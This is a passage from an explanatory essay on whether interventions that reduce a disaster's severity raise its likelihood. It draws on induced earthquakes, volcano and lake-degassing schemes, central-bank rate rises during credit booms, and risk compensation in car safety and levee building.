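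Covering the fault's full length of about 1,300 kilometres would take some 500 wells. They would reach only about the top third of the fault, which extends 16 to 19 kilometres down. A rupture that broke through one strengthened patch would also be larger, and so harder to stop, when it reached the next. Raleigh and colleagues admitted that they knew neither the stress in the fault nor how easily water flows through it, and that a few exploratory holes might show the idea to be too dangerous or expensive. Nobody tried it. "There was a lot of hubris in the 70s," the USGS seismologist Arthur McGarr said in Physics Today's *Looking back at a one-off attempt at earthquake control* (2016).

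Industry has since triggered earthquakes on a much larger scale as a side effect. The central and eastern United States averaged 21 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more between 1973 and 2008, but had 659 in 2014, according to USGS. The increase coincided with the disposal of wastewater, much of it from oil and gas production, in deep wells.

### Does the injected volume limit the earthquake?

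Geothermal projects at Basel in Switzerland (2006) and Pohang in South Korea (2017) triggered earthquakes by pumping water into deep rock. The Pohang earthquake reached magnitude 5.4 or 5.5, depending on the estimate. Domenico Giardini, a geologist at ETH Zurich, told the news agency AFP that the operators had unknowingly begun injecting on a large fault (*Groundbreaking*, The Standard, Kenya, 2026). The water only started the slip, and nearly all the energy came from strain that was already there.

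*Cycled Fluid Injection Limits Maximum Earthquake Size* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at both sites the largest earthquake came after injection had stopped. High pressure near a well keeps spreading through the fault after the pumps shut down, and months or even years later it can reach a part that is ready to slip. An operator who plans to stop at the first worrying tremor may therefore stop too late. At Rangely the crew stopped injecting water and also drew some back out.

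Limiting the amount of water injected would be a simpler safeguard. McGarr proposed in 2014 that the seismic moment of the largest possible earthquake is proportional to the injected volume. Seismic moment is the area that slips times the distance it slips times the stiffness of the rock. It rises about 32-fold per unit of magnitude, so under McGarr's rule, injecting ten times as much water raises the maximum magnitude by about 0.7.

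The Pohang earthquake exceeded that limit, as did one of about magnitude 4.6 at Fox Creek in Canada. In Geng and colleagues' model, the maximum moment instead grows as volume to the power 1.5, so ten times as much water adds one magnitude. Simple counting gives the same result. If ten times as much water sets off ten times as many earthquakes, and earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, the largest will typically be one magnitude larger. On that view, volume determines how many earthquakes start, each with some chance of growing, but sets no upper limit on their size.

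One physical explanation for the exceptions is that some ruptures escape the pressurised zone instead of stopping inside it. Once a rupture escapes, how far it goes depends mainly on the length of the fault and the strain already on it, not on the volume of water.

The model proposed by Geng and colleagues sets a maximum earthquake size, but that maximum depends on the thickness and stiffness of the fault as well as the volume of water. Their coefficient ranges from 2.0 × 10⁸ to 7.0 × 10¹², a factor of 35,000 in moment, or about three magnitudes. For the same volume, the limit could be magnitude 3 on one fault and magnitude 6 on another. The range may be narrower in the field, because it covers laboratory samples as well as real faults. But an operator who doesn't know that a large fault is there can't use the model to choose a safe volume.

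### Splitting the slip, or slowing it down

In the laboratory, Geng and colleagues replaced one large slip with many small ones. They cut a fault through sandstone cylinders 10 centimetres long, loaded each to about 90 percent of its peak strength, and injected about 3.6 millilitres of water over 24 minutes. Continuous injection produced one large slip. When they split the injection into 24 cycles, the largest slip had about a twelfth of that slip's moment, but the total slip and total moment hardly changed. Extracting water between injections also suppressed the slip that otherwise continued during the pauses.

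However, these faults all slid stably, so the experiment did not include the runaway rupture that makes the exchange dangerous in the field. Repeated cycles also seemed to weaken the fault. The final friction fell from about 0.31 to below 0.10 as the number of cycles rose. Geng and colleagues warn that even well-regulated injection can start a dangerous earthquake on a fault that is already close to slipping.

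Researchers have also begun trying to trigger earthquakes of a chosen size in real rock. In April 2026, Giardini's team injected 750 cubic metres of water over four days into a fault at the BedrettoLab, beneath the Swiss Alps. They ran the pumps from Zurich and kept everyone out of the tunnel. They wanted a magnitude 1 earthquake and got about 8,000 tiny ones, the largest of magnitude −0.14. That earthquake released about a fiftieth of the energy of a magnitude 1, though Giardini described it as just below the target. Some of the earthquakes surprised the team by occurring on other faults, perpendicular to the injected one. The team planned to try again for magnitude 1 in June.

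Producing a smaller earthquake than intended is harmless in a tunnel experiment, but a programme on a large fault would need the same precision to avoid producing a larger one. Eos' *Enhancing Induced Seismicity* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in the same laboratory, in which magnitude depended strongly on both the injection procedure and the site. If so, a procedure that works on one fault may not work on another.

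Another approach is to make the fault slide slowly, releasing the strain without an earthquake. *Controlling seismic activity through fluid injections*, from the European Commission's research service CORDIS, describes CoQuake, a project that used control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. A controller measures the slip and continually adjusts the fluid pressure to keep the slip slow. In Physics World's *Earthquake intensities could be reduced by injecting fluids*, project leader Ioannis Stefanou compared this to cruise control but said it was much harder than for cars.

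If slow slip worked in the field, it would reduce severity without raising likelihood, because nobody would need to trigger a million earthquakes. CoQuake showed that it works in theory and on laboratory stand-ins for a single, mature fault. The unexpected slip at BedrettoLab suggests that real rock would be harder to control, partly because water injected to steady one fault can set off its neighbours. If the controller failed halfway through, a large fault would be left under high fluid pressure, much as at Pohang. A follow-on project, INJECT, is studying how to limit earthquakes from underground energy production and storage.

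### Weakening or delaying an eruption

A supervolcanic eruption is about ten times as powerful as the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. It could block sunlight for years and cause mass starvation. Denkenberger and Blair (2018), in *Interventions that May Prevent or Mollify Supervolcanic Eruptions*, list 64 interventions and assess the feasibility and risk of 38. The list includes venting magma, strengthening the rock above it, disrupting the plume of ash and provoking a less intense eruption.

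Provoking a weaker eruption makes the disaster certain, so to break even, the cut in severity must equal one minus the chance that the disaster would have happened anyway. Estimates of how often supereruptions happen worldwide range from about once in 10,000 years to once in 130,000. At one in 30,000 years, the chance in a century is about 0.3 percent, so a provoked eruption would have to be 99.7 percent less harmful to break even over that period. An eruption a tenth as powerful as a supereruption, like the one before 1816, would have to do less than a three-hundredth of the harm. The requirement for any single volcano is even stricter, because the worldwide rate covers all of them. If scientists could forecast a 20 percent chance of an eruption at one volcano within a century, an 80 percent cut would be enough, but they cannot yet make such forecasts.

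Denkenberger and Blair favour delaying an eruption. Soil piled over the magma chamber, or water held there by dams, would put more pressure on the magma, which would then need more pressure of its own to break through. They estimate, to within a factor of about ten, that either method could delay an eruption by a century on average. Building the dams would take one year of effort, and piling up the soil would take 15.

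One objection is that the eventual eruption may be larger, because magma keeps accumulating under the heavier lid. If the supply is steady and eruptions at the volcano are tens of thousands of years apart, another century adds well under 1 percent to the accumulated magma. That increase would be small compared with the benefit of having 100 years to find a permanent solution. But nobody knows how a chamber that fails at a higher pressure would erupt, and severity may not increase in proportion to the extra magma.

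The average delay is also a poor guide to the risk in the coming decades. In the online discussion of Denkenberger and Blair's paper, a reader compared two ways pressure might build up. If it rises steadily, a heavier lid postpones every eruption by about 100 years, and an eruption in the next 50 becomes much less likely. If it rises in large jumps about 1,000 years apart, most jumps that would have broken the old lid will also break the heavier one. Perhaps one in ten falls short, which delays the eruption by another 1,000 years, until the next jump. The average delay is again 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 years, but an eruption in the near term is still 90 percent as likely as before.

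Denkenberger replied that he had not refined the estimates because preparing foods that don't depend on sunlight would probably cost less and would also protect against other catastrophes. Stored or alternative food reduces the harm from an eruption without disturbing the magma, so its benefit only has to exceed its price.

### Five holes in magma

In response to the suggestion of drilling into Yellowstone to relieve the pressure, the USGS warns that depressurisation helps to drive magma to the surface, and that attempts to cool and depressurise a magma system could have effects that include "making an eruption more likely" (quoted in Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani, 2023, *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering*). As the pressure falls, dissolved gas forms bubbles in the magma, as it does in a newly opened bottle of fizzy drink. The bubbles expand and push the magma upward.

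According to the same answer, drilling would also do very little, because minerals crystallising from the hot fluids would quickly seal any hole. The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different holes. A narrow hole would seal without relieving any pressure, while one that stayed open and was wide enough to relieve the pressure would be dangerous.

Cassidy and colleagues count five occasions when people accidentally drilled into magma in Hawaii, Iceland and Kenya, mostly while looking for geothermal energy. None caused an eruption, but the crews lost drill bits or had to use other holes. In Hawaii in 2005, magma rose 8 metres up the well.

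Five uneventful cases prove very little. If each drilling has a chance p of causing an eruption, independently of the others, the chance that all five pass quietly is (1 − p)⁵. The highest value of p that would still produce five quiet drillings at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the chance per drilling. The record doesn't show that the chance is anywhere near that high. With a chance of 1 percent, all five would pass quietly 95 percent of the time, and with a chance of 10 percent they would do so 59 percent of the time, so the record hardly distinguishes between the two.

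For larger numbers of uneventful trials, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 298 uneventful drillings. The earthquake programme described earlier, in which each small earthquake must have less than a one in a million chance of growing, would need about three million uneventful trials, or 300 years at 10,000 a year.

The bound also holds only if the next drilling resembles the last five. Cassidy and colleagues say the five are probably far from representative. They infer that small bodies of magma are hard to detect, since these crews hit magma they had not expected. Anyone drilling to prevent an eruption would pick a large chamber already under high pressure, where a small disturbance is most likely to matter.

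Physical models may therefore be more useful here than the count. According to Cassidy and colleagues, early modelling suggests that drilling alone is unlikely to cause an eruption, especially in silica-rich magma. But rapid cooling by extensive geothermal production could force gas out of the magma and trigger one, which is a problem for proposals to prevent eruptions by extracting heat. Cassidy and colleagues conclude that the risks are too great to justify intervening in the short term, but they support research. They expect companies to drill near magma more often for energy and metals in any case.

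### Removing the water above a volcano

Engineers in Indonesia had more success with the volcano Kelud, where they drained the crater lake and left the magma alone. This made eruptions less harmful without making them more likely. In 1919 Kelud erupted through the lake and caused mudflows that killed more than 5,000 people. By 1926 engineers had drilled tunnels through the crater wall and drained most of the water. When Kelud erupted again in 1951, the lake held 90 percent less water, and the mudflows were smaller and didn't travel as far.

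The 1951 eruption ended this protection by blocking the tunnels and deepening the crater. A large lake formed again, and mudflows from the next eruption, in 1966, killed about 300 people. A drained load can build up again, and the release may destroy the equipment that kept it low.

### Lake Nyos

Lake Nyos, in Cameroon, held large amounts of dissolved carbon dioxide in its deepest water. The weight of the water above kept the gas in solution. If something lifts some of the deep water in such a lake, the pressure on that water falls and bubbles form. The bubbles make the water lighter, so it rises faster and draws up more water behind it. This is called a limnic eruption. In 1986 one at Lake Nyos released a cloud of carbon dioxide, which is heavier than air, so it flowed downhill and suffocated about 1,700 people and 3,000 livestock.

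The pipes that later drained the gas use the same process. Engineers lower a pipe into the deep water and pump some of it up. Near the top, the gas comes out of solution, and the bubbles make the water in the pipe lighter than the water outside. The heavier water outside then pushes more water up the pipe, so the flow continues after the pump is turned off. The gas escapes at the surface in amounts small enough to disperse.

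Researchers proposed the idea at a UNESCO meeting in Cameroon in 1987. About three years later the physicist Michel Halbwachs and colleagues demonstrated it at Nyos and at nearby Lake Monoun with a garden hose. With funding from the United Nations Development Programme, engineers slowly added more and wider pipes, and by 2018 both lakes were fully degassed.

The fear was that uncontrolled siphoning might make the whole lake turn over and cause the eruption it was meant to prevent. Cassidy and colleagues write that experts considered this risk low because attempts to extract methane from Lake Kivu in the 1960s had used the same principle without an eruption. This is even weaker statistical evidence than the five drillings, since one trial without an eruption gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 95 percent on the probability of an eruption.

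The project was reasonable because engineers could test it in stages. A garden hose moves so little water that it could hardly have overturned the lake, and closing it stops the flow. Before fitting a wider pipe, the team could measure the gas and the layers of water to see how the lake had responded. Each pipe also permanently removed some of the gas, so the lake contained less of it by the time the larger pipes were used.

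Nobody can test a fault this way. A small earthquake begins like a large one and no valve can stop a rupture, so a small trial can have a very large result. The strain along a whole fault is also harder to measure directly than the gas in a sample of lake water. At Nyos the bubbles formed inside a pipe while the rest of the deep water stayed under pressure, but lowering the pressure in a magma chamber can make bubbles form throughout it. Cassidy and colleagues see a parallel between Nyos and accidental drilling into magma, since in both cases an earlier attempt had done no harm. But the hose at Nyos removed gas in the same way as the later pipes, while none of the five boreholes removed a significant part of a volcano's load.

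Degassing also adds a risk during the work but removes one that would otherwise continue. If the chance of another natural eruption had been 1 percent a year, to take an invented figure, the chance of at least one in 50 years would have been 39 percent, so even a 10 percent chance of triggering an eruption during the work would have been worth accepting.

On the same assumption, each decade of delay before large pipes were in place would have carried a nearly 10 percent chance of another disaster. Small steps are worth that risk when they reveal something that makes the next step safer, but they are much less worthwhile once the main uncertainty is gone.

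### Lake Kivu

Lake Kivu, on the border between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, contains methane as well as carbon dioxide. Companies extract the methane for fuel, and it could be worth $42 billion over 50 years. Cassidy and colleagues reported that, as of 2023, extraction was continuing successfully under frequent monitoring.

Commercial extraction reduces the amount of gas in the lake, but its main purpose is to produce gas, and the most profitable method is not necessarily the safest. The main worry is the deep water that operators pump back into the lake after removing the methane. It may carry toxins into the shallow water and kill wildlife there. It may also disturb the layers that hold down the remaining gas and trigger a mass release.

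Years of operation without an eruption are weak evidence that this won't happen. Ten such years would still be compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a chance of up to 26 percent a year. Measurements of the layers can give a much earlier warning, but the warning helps only if operators stop, or change where they return the water, when the layers begin to weaken.

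## Raising interest rates during credit booms

In a credit boom, households and firms borrow unusually fast, often to buy houses or shares whose prices are rising. The debt builds up like strain on a fault, and a financial crisis, in which banks fail or need rescuing, releases it. Unlike that strain, the burden of debt can also ease harmlessly, as borrowers repay what they owe or their incomes catch up.

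*Leaning against the wind* means setting interest rates somewhat higher than inflation and unemployment alone would justify, to restrain borrowing and asset prices. Supporters hope that this makes a crisis less likely, or that a small crisis now will prevent a larger one later. But higher rates also increase the payments on many existing debts and push down the prices of the houses and shares that people borrowed to buy. Borrowers may then default, which may cause a crisis.

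Schularick, ter Steege and Ward (2021), in *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk*, contrast two American booms. The Federal Reserve, worried about share prices, commercial property and the lending behind both, raised its rate from 3.5 to 6 percent between January 1928 and August 1929. Most economic historians think this helped trigger the Great Depression. In the 2000s, the Fed chose not to use interest rates to restrain a boom in credit and housing, which ended in the crisis of 2008. People on each side of the debate over raising rates cite the episode that supports their view, but nobody knows what would have happened under the opposite policy in either case.

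### Rate rises forced from abroad

Central banks tend to raise rates when an economy is overheating, and overheated economies are more prone to crises anyway. Comparing many booms therefore can't show by itself that rate rises cause crises.

Schularick and colleagues avoid this problem by studying countries with fixed exchange rates. If a country promises to keep its currency at a fixed value in German marks, and money can cross the border freely, investors will move their savings to whichever currency pays more interest. The country's central bank then has to follow German rates closely or abandon the fixed value. In December 1991, the German central bank surprised markets by raising one of its rates to 9.75 percent to fight inflation after reunification. Sweden's central bank had to raise its own rate too, although Swedish credit and housing were booming. The German central bank was not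 reacting to Swedish debt, so this was what economists call a natural experiment, and what followed in Sweden is better evidence of what a rate rise does.

The study covers 17 advanced economies since 1870. It uses only the part of each foreign rate change that could not be predicted from earlier economic data, and only countries whose exchange rates had been fixed for at least two years. A surprise change of one percentage point in the foreign rate moved the local rate by about 0.6 points. The foreign rate rose in 98 of the study's 171 credit booms in countries with fixed exchange rates. A year counts as a boom if credit is growing and above its trend, judged only from data up to that year, so a central bank could have recognised the boom at the time.

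The method would give misleading results if the foreign rate rise hurt the country in another way, such as by reducing German purchases of Swedish goods. Schularick and colleagues estimated such effects from countries with floating exchange rates, which don't have to copy the foreign rate. Correcting for these effects did not change the main result. The United States was not following another country's rate in 1928 or in the 2000s, so the study doesn't directly settle either American case.

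### The effect on likelihood

In the October 2020 version of the paper, Schularick and colleagues report the following effects of a one-point rise. The last column applies the break-even rule.

| Sample | Average annual crisis risk | Added risk | Break-even reduction in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 3.4% | 2 points | 37% |
| Credit booms | 4.8% | 4 points | 45% |
| Booms in credit and house prices | 5.2% | 6 to 8 points | 54 to 61% |
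| Booms in credit and share prices | 4.7% | 6 to 8 points | 56 to 63% |

They describe the risk of a crisis in credit booms as rising from 4.8 percent to around 10 percent, though adding 4 points gives 8.8 percent. At 10 percent, a crisis would have to become 52 percent less severe for the rate increase to break even, so with either figure the severity would have to fall by about half.

These estimates assume that rate rises and rate cuts have equal and opposite effects. When the researchers estimated rises separately, a one-point rise added 3.6 points to the annual risk across all years and 8 to 14 points in the three kinds of boom. With a starting risk of about 5 percent, severity in booms would have to fall by roughly 60 to 75 percent to offset the added risk. But the difference between rises and cuts was rarely statistically significant, so these larger figures are less certain. The paper's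 introduction gives a figure of about 10 points for booms, which is closer to the separate estimates for rises than to the earlier estimate of 4 points for credit booms.

The added risk lasted about two years. In the main estimates, the only significant later fall in risk came in the fourth year, in booms that combined credit and share prices. A one-year comparison may therefore undervalue leaning, if leaning makes crises milder for longer than it makes them more likely. Suppose a credit boom lasts five years with a 4.8 percent annual risk of crisis, and a rate rise increases this to 10 percent for the first two. The chance of a crisis within the five years rises from 22 to 30 percent, and the break-even reduction in severity is 28 percent instead of about half.

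If the chance of a crisis is 4.8 percent a year, 78 percent of five-year periods pass without one, and waiting would have turned out well in those periods. The argument for a small crisis now is much weaker if a large one probably would not have happened within five years anyway.

Schularick and colleagues found no clear advantage to raising rates in the first year of a boom rather than later. In credit booms, early rises appeared to add less risk of a crisis, but the difference could be due to chance. In booms that included house prices, timing made little difference. Early rises were significantly less harmful only in booms that included share prices, and even then they did not lower the risk. Defining "early" as the first two years or the first half of the boom gave similar results.

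### The effect on severity

Schularick and colleagues tested whether leaning makes crises milder by comparing crises that followed different amounts of leaning over the previous one, three and five years. They again used rate changes forced from abroad. Output fell about 8 percent below trend over the five years after a crisis, whether or not the central bank had leaned. To break even in a credit boom, leaning would have had to cut that loss to about 4 percent, or to a little under 6 percent on the five-year calculation.

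Crises appeared somewhat milder after a year of raising interest rates during booms in both credit and house prices, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Because crises are rare, a study like this could miss a modest reduction in severity. To be worthwhile, however, the policy would have to reduce severity by a large amount, and there is no reliable evidence that it does.

Other researchers estimate smaller losses from a crisis. The World Economic Forum (2015) reports that the economists Christina and David Romer found that output falls by about 3 to 4 percent after a moderate crisis. The break-even reduction stays the same, so if the usual loss is 4 percent, leaning has to bring it down to about 2 percent to break even.

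Sufi and Taylor attribute the harm partly to the crisis itself and partly to the imbalances that came before it, so an earlier crisis that arrives when there is less debt should do less damage. But higher rates may trigger a crisis much faster than they reduce debt. Svensson (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind*, points out that people take out or renew only a fraction of all mortgages each year, so a higher rate reduces total debt slowly. It also slows the growth of prices and incomes, which makes existing debts harder to repay. Several studies he cites found that higher rates increased debt relative to national income. If so, a central bank that keeps rates higher for a year or two may trigger a crisis while the debt burden is almost as large as before.

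### Surprises and rules

Schularick and colleagues stress that their results apply to one-off decisions, not to a rule that a central bank announces in advance and follows in every boom. Lenders who expected higher rates whenever credit grew too fast might lend less in the first place, and the study cannot show whether they would, because the rate rises it examined were forced and unexpected. But a central bank adopting such a rule would first have to convince people that it meant to follow it, which could take a long time because booms are infrequent. Until then, its rate rises would look much like the ones in the study.

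Fixed exchange rates may also make rate rises more dangerous, because a central bank that has to defend its currency may be unable to cut rates again when banks get into trouble. The study's estimates could therefore overstate the danger for a country with a floating exchange rate, where the central bank raises rates by choice and can reverse the rise.

### What years of low rates do

The study follows each country for only five years after a rate change. *Loose Monetary Policy and Financial Instability* (Grimm, Jordà and colleagues, 2026) follows countries for longer, and its results are more favourable to higher rates. Schularick co-wrote both papers, and both use rate changes forced on countries from abroad.

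Grimm and colleagues measure how loose policy is by how far the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) is below the *natural rate*, the real rate that would keep the economy at full employment with stable inflation. They average this gap over five years, for 18 countries between 1870 and 2020. On average, the chance that a crisis starts within any three-year period is 10.5 percent. When policy has averaged one percentage point too loose over five years, the chance of a crisis 5 to 7 years later is 2.2 points higher in a simple comparison and 5.8 points higher in the natural experiment. For later periods, the estimated risk in the natural experiment is above 20 percent. In the simple comparison, unusually tight policy lowered the risk by about as much as unusually loose policy raised it.

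Grimm and colleagues found that the gap between the real interest rate and the natural rate predicted crises, but the level of the real rate alone did not. Nobody can observe the natural rate directly, so the researchers had to estimate it from long-run trends in interest rates and inflation. A central bank acting on their findings would also have to rely on an uncertain estimate.

The two papers are compatible, because the added risk from raising rates comes early and the benefit comes late. Schularick and colleagues also found that rate cuts reduced annual crisis risk, by 2.7 percentage points after two years in the full sample. Cutting rates may therefore be like putting out forest fires, since it makes a crisis less likely in the short term but can leave more debt in place when a later one comes.

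Raising rates during a credit boom looks like a mistake over five years, but over 15 it might prevent more crises than it causes. A one-point rise adds 4 or 5 points of annual crisis risk for two years, or about 8 to 10 points in total. If the effects of tight and loose policy mirror each other, keeping policy one point tighter for five years would remove about 5.8 points of risk from one three-year period and perhaps 10 from a later one, both beginning roughly a decade after the tightening starts. This rough comparison is speculative, because Grimm and colleagues did not estimate the effect of tightening in the middle of a boom, when much of the debt already exists.

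### Cutting rates and then raising them

Jiménez, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises*, find that a rate rise increases the risk of a crisis mainly when it follows a long period of cuts. In their data, which cover 17 countries over 150 years, the chance of a crisis in the next three years was 18 percent when rates had fallen over five years and then risen over three, about double the average. Using rate changes forced from abroad, they estimate that a rise of one percentage point over three years, after five years of cuts, adds 12 percentage points to the three-year risk.

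The risk was much higher if there was also a boom, defined as unusually fast growth in both credit and asset prices. When a boom coincided with rate cuts followed by rises, the three-year risk was 36 percent. With only one of the two, it was about 10 percent, close to the average.

Loan records from Spain between 1995 and 2008 suggest that rate cuts helped build up the risky lending that made later rate rises more damaging. After long periods of falling rates, banks that already had many bad loans lent more to risky construction and property firms. When rates rose, defaults increased, most of all on those loans.

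If raising rates caused the whole difference between a 10 and a 36 percent chance of a crisis, it would have to make crises 72 percent less severe for the expected damage to stay the same. It probably caused only part of the difference, because central banks may raise rates in the booms that are already the most dangerous. But every deep banking crisis in these countries since the Second World War came after rate cuts followed by rises, so raising rates late in a boom has not reliably kept crises small.

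This also weakens a common argument for acting during a boom, which is that a crisis is already likely. Research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, described in Harvard Magazine, covered 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. After three years of rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about 40 percent, compared with 7 percent in normal times. It was more than 68 percent when the warning signs appeared among both households and businesses. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that waiting is unwise at such odds and favour leaning against the wind.

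At a starting risk of 40 percent, the exchange does look better. If raising rates added another 10 points, a 20 percent fall in severity would be enough to offset it. But the 40 percent is an average over booms in which central banks did different things. If Jiménez and colleagues are right, much of it comes from booms in which rates rose after long cuts, so the risk from leaving rates alone could be far lower. Greenwood accepts that timing matters and warns that acting late in a boom makes the problem worse.

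A central bank can't always leave rates alone, though. In 2022, central banks in the United States and Europe raised rates to fight inflation, not to restrain a credit boom, and several banks failed in March 2023. A country with a lot of debt may have to accept either higher inflation or a greater risk of a crisis. Avoiding long periods of excessively low rates would make a country less likely to face that choice. Raising rates in the first year of a boom is a different policy, because borrowing may already have been cheap for years by then.

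### The cost of a weaker economy

Higher rates also put people out of work whether or not a crisis follows. Svensson argues that earlier calculations left out the larger part of the harm, which is that a crisis does more damage when it hits an economy that is already weak.

In his example, harm equals the square of the gap between actual unemployment and its best sustainable level. Suppose the gap is zero without leaning, and a crisis adds 5 points, causing 25 units of harm. If leaning has already raised unemployment by half a point, harm is 0.25 without a crisis and 5.5², or 30.25, with one. Leaning has therefore made the crisis 21 percent more severe.

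Leaning therefore reduces expected harm only if it makes a crisis considerably less likely. If p is the chance of a crisis without leaning and q the chance with it, expected harm is 25p without leaning and 0.25 + 30q with it. When p is 10 percent, q has to be below 7.5 percent. The higher likelihood that Schularick and colleagues found would make leaning worse in both likelihood and severity.

This example assumes that a crisis adds the same 5 points of unemployment with or without leaning. A central bank that starts with a higher rate has more room to cut it in a crisis, which could offset some of the extra harm.

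For his full analysis, Svensson used published estimates of how interest rates affect debt and how debt affects crises, choosing figures that were typical or favourable to leaning against the wind. The costs still exceeded the benefits by a wide margin. To reverse the result, the effect of rates on the likelihood or severity of crises would have to be at least five standard errors larger than those estimates. In slides from the previous year, *CB Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2016), Svensson judged the effect of rates on the size of a crisis small enough to disregard.

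His result depends on rates affecting crises mainly through the amount of debt. He also argues that if higher rates don't change debt in the long run, they only postpone the risk, because borrowing grows faster later to make up for the slowdown. Grimm and colleagues measured the link between policy and crises without assuming that it works through debt alone, and found large effects many years later. A cost-benefit analysis based on their estimates could be more favourable to persistently tighter policy, though it would also have to include the unemployment over all those years.

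### Bank capital and limits on lending

Regulators can also act on banks and borrowers without changing interest rates. For example, they can require banks to hold more capital, which means getting a larger share of their funds from owners, who take the first losses. A bank with more capital can survive more defaults, so the same fall in house prices does less harm. Like a wall that deflects avalanches away from a road, capital reduces the damage without triggering the event.

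Svensson cites a 2016 study in which Dagher and colleagues estimated that moderately higher bank capital could have greatly reduced the number of banking crises in rich countries since 1970. They did not compare countries that raised their capital requirements with countries that didn't. Higher requirements can do harm if regulators impose them suddenly in a boom, because banks may meet them by lending less.

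Another option is to limit how much people can borrow against the value of a house. This slows the growth of debt without raising payments on existing mortgages. Svensson also cites Korinek and Simsek, who found that such measures can deal effectively with excessive household debt and that interest rates are probably a worse tool. But a strict limit in the middle of a boom would shut some buyers out of the market. If house prices depended on those buyers, the limit could trigger the same fall in prices as a rate rise.

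Grimm and colleagues leave open whether these rules prevent the crises that follow loose monetary policy, because regulators didn't have such tools for most of the 150 years studied.

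## How people's behaviour changes the trade-off

A wall that deflects avalanches, or extra capital in a bank, reduces the harm from a disaster without setting one off. But people who know that a disaster would hurt them less may do less to avoid it, which can make it more likely.

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) distinguish two ways of spending money on safety. *Self-insurance* makes a loss smaller if it happens, and *self-protection* makes it less likely. A sprinkler limits the damage from a house fire, while replacing old wiring makes a fire less likely.

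Making a disaster less severe reduces the benefit of making it less likely, and vice versa. Suppose a fire would do $1 million of damage and new wiring would lower its likelihood by one percentage point. The wiring prevents $10,000 of damage on average, or $5,000 if a sprinkler would halve the damage. If the wiring costs $7,000, it is worth buying only if there is no sprinkler. If it costs $3,000, it is worth buying either way, so the sprinkler gives the owner no reason to skip it.

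Insurance can make people less careful in the same way, because the insurer pays for part of the loss. Ehrlich and Becker show that it can also make them more careful if taking precautions lowers their premium. Fabian, an economist at Brown University, found that new building declined when the American federal flood insurance programme raised premiums to match flood risk more closely.

### How much of the gain is lost

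The blog Healthcare Economist describes Ehrlich and Becker's basic set-up, in which the probability of a loss falls as a person puts in more effort. For a simple version, let e be what a driver spends on care, including the time lost by driving slowly, and let the likelihood of a crash be p = k/e, so that doubling the care halves the likelihood. The driver chooses e to minimise the cost of care plus expected harm:

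e + pS = e + kS/e.

The slope, 1 − kS/e², is zero at e = √(kS). The likelihood is then √(k/S) and expected harm is √(kS).

Suppose a better car cuts severity by 19 percent, to 0.81S. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the driver takes 10 percent less care and the likelihood rises by 11 percent. Expected harm falls by 10 percent instead of 19, so the driver's response cancels about half the gain. The car still passes the break-even test, because an 11 percent rise in likelihood requires only a 10 percent cut in severity to offset it.

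If the car hits pedestrians as hard as before, they get none of that cut, and their expected harm rises by the full 11 percent. The driver gains very little from taking less care, since their total burden (care plus expected harm) falls by 10 percent instead of 9.5 percent. If pedestrians originally bore more than about 47 percent of the expected harm, the safer car increases total expected harm.

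These results depend on how well care works. The table shows the response to the same 19 percent cut in severity under four assumptions.

| Likelihood at care e | Rise in likelihood, and in bystanders' expected harm | Fall in the driver's expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| k/e^0.25 (care has little effect) | 4% | 16% |
| k/e | 11% | 10% |
| k/e⁴ | 18% | 4% |
| Falls by a constant fraction with each unit of care | 23% | 0% |

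In the last row, the driver's response cancels the entire gain. A sensible driver could therefore offset anywhere from very little of a safety improvement to all of it, and only measurement can show how much drivers offset on real roads.

### Safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required car makers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens and dual brakes (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks, which is called *risk compensation* or the Peltzman effect. He concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths, because more deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

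The claim that extra crashes cancel the benefit of safety equipment is a strong one. If bystanders account for a fifth of deaths and the equipment makes crashes 19 percent less deadly for occupants, crashes would have to become 18 percent more frequent to cancel the benefit. That is well above the 11 percent in the basic model.

Peltzman inferred the effect from trends in published death figures and economic variables, so his result depends on his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, notes that several other researchers had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

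In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety equipment appeared to far outweigh it. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence on ordinary drivers, who may not even know that their steering column absorbs energy.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that a crash would kill them, which fits the model, in which a person takes less care because a crash has become less severe. This is probably close to the largest response anyone could expect, because racing drivers know exactly how safe their cars are and win by going faster, an incentive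 few commuters have.

### Building behind levees

A levee has the opposite effect from a seat belt. It makes floods less likely, and people respond by building more in their path, so a flood that does overtop the levee destroys more than it would have before. Researchers call this the *levee effect* or the *safe development paradox*.

*Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-cover data. After a levee was built, urban expansion sped up by 62 percent on the protected floodplain, against 29 percent in the surrounding county. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50 percent compared with areas that had none. The effect shrank over time but lasted for decades.

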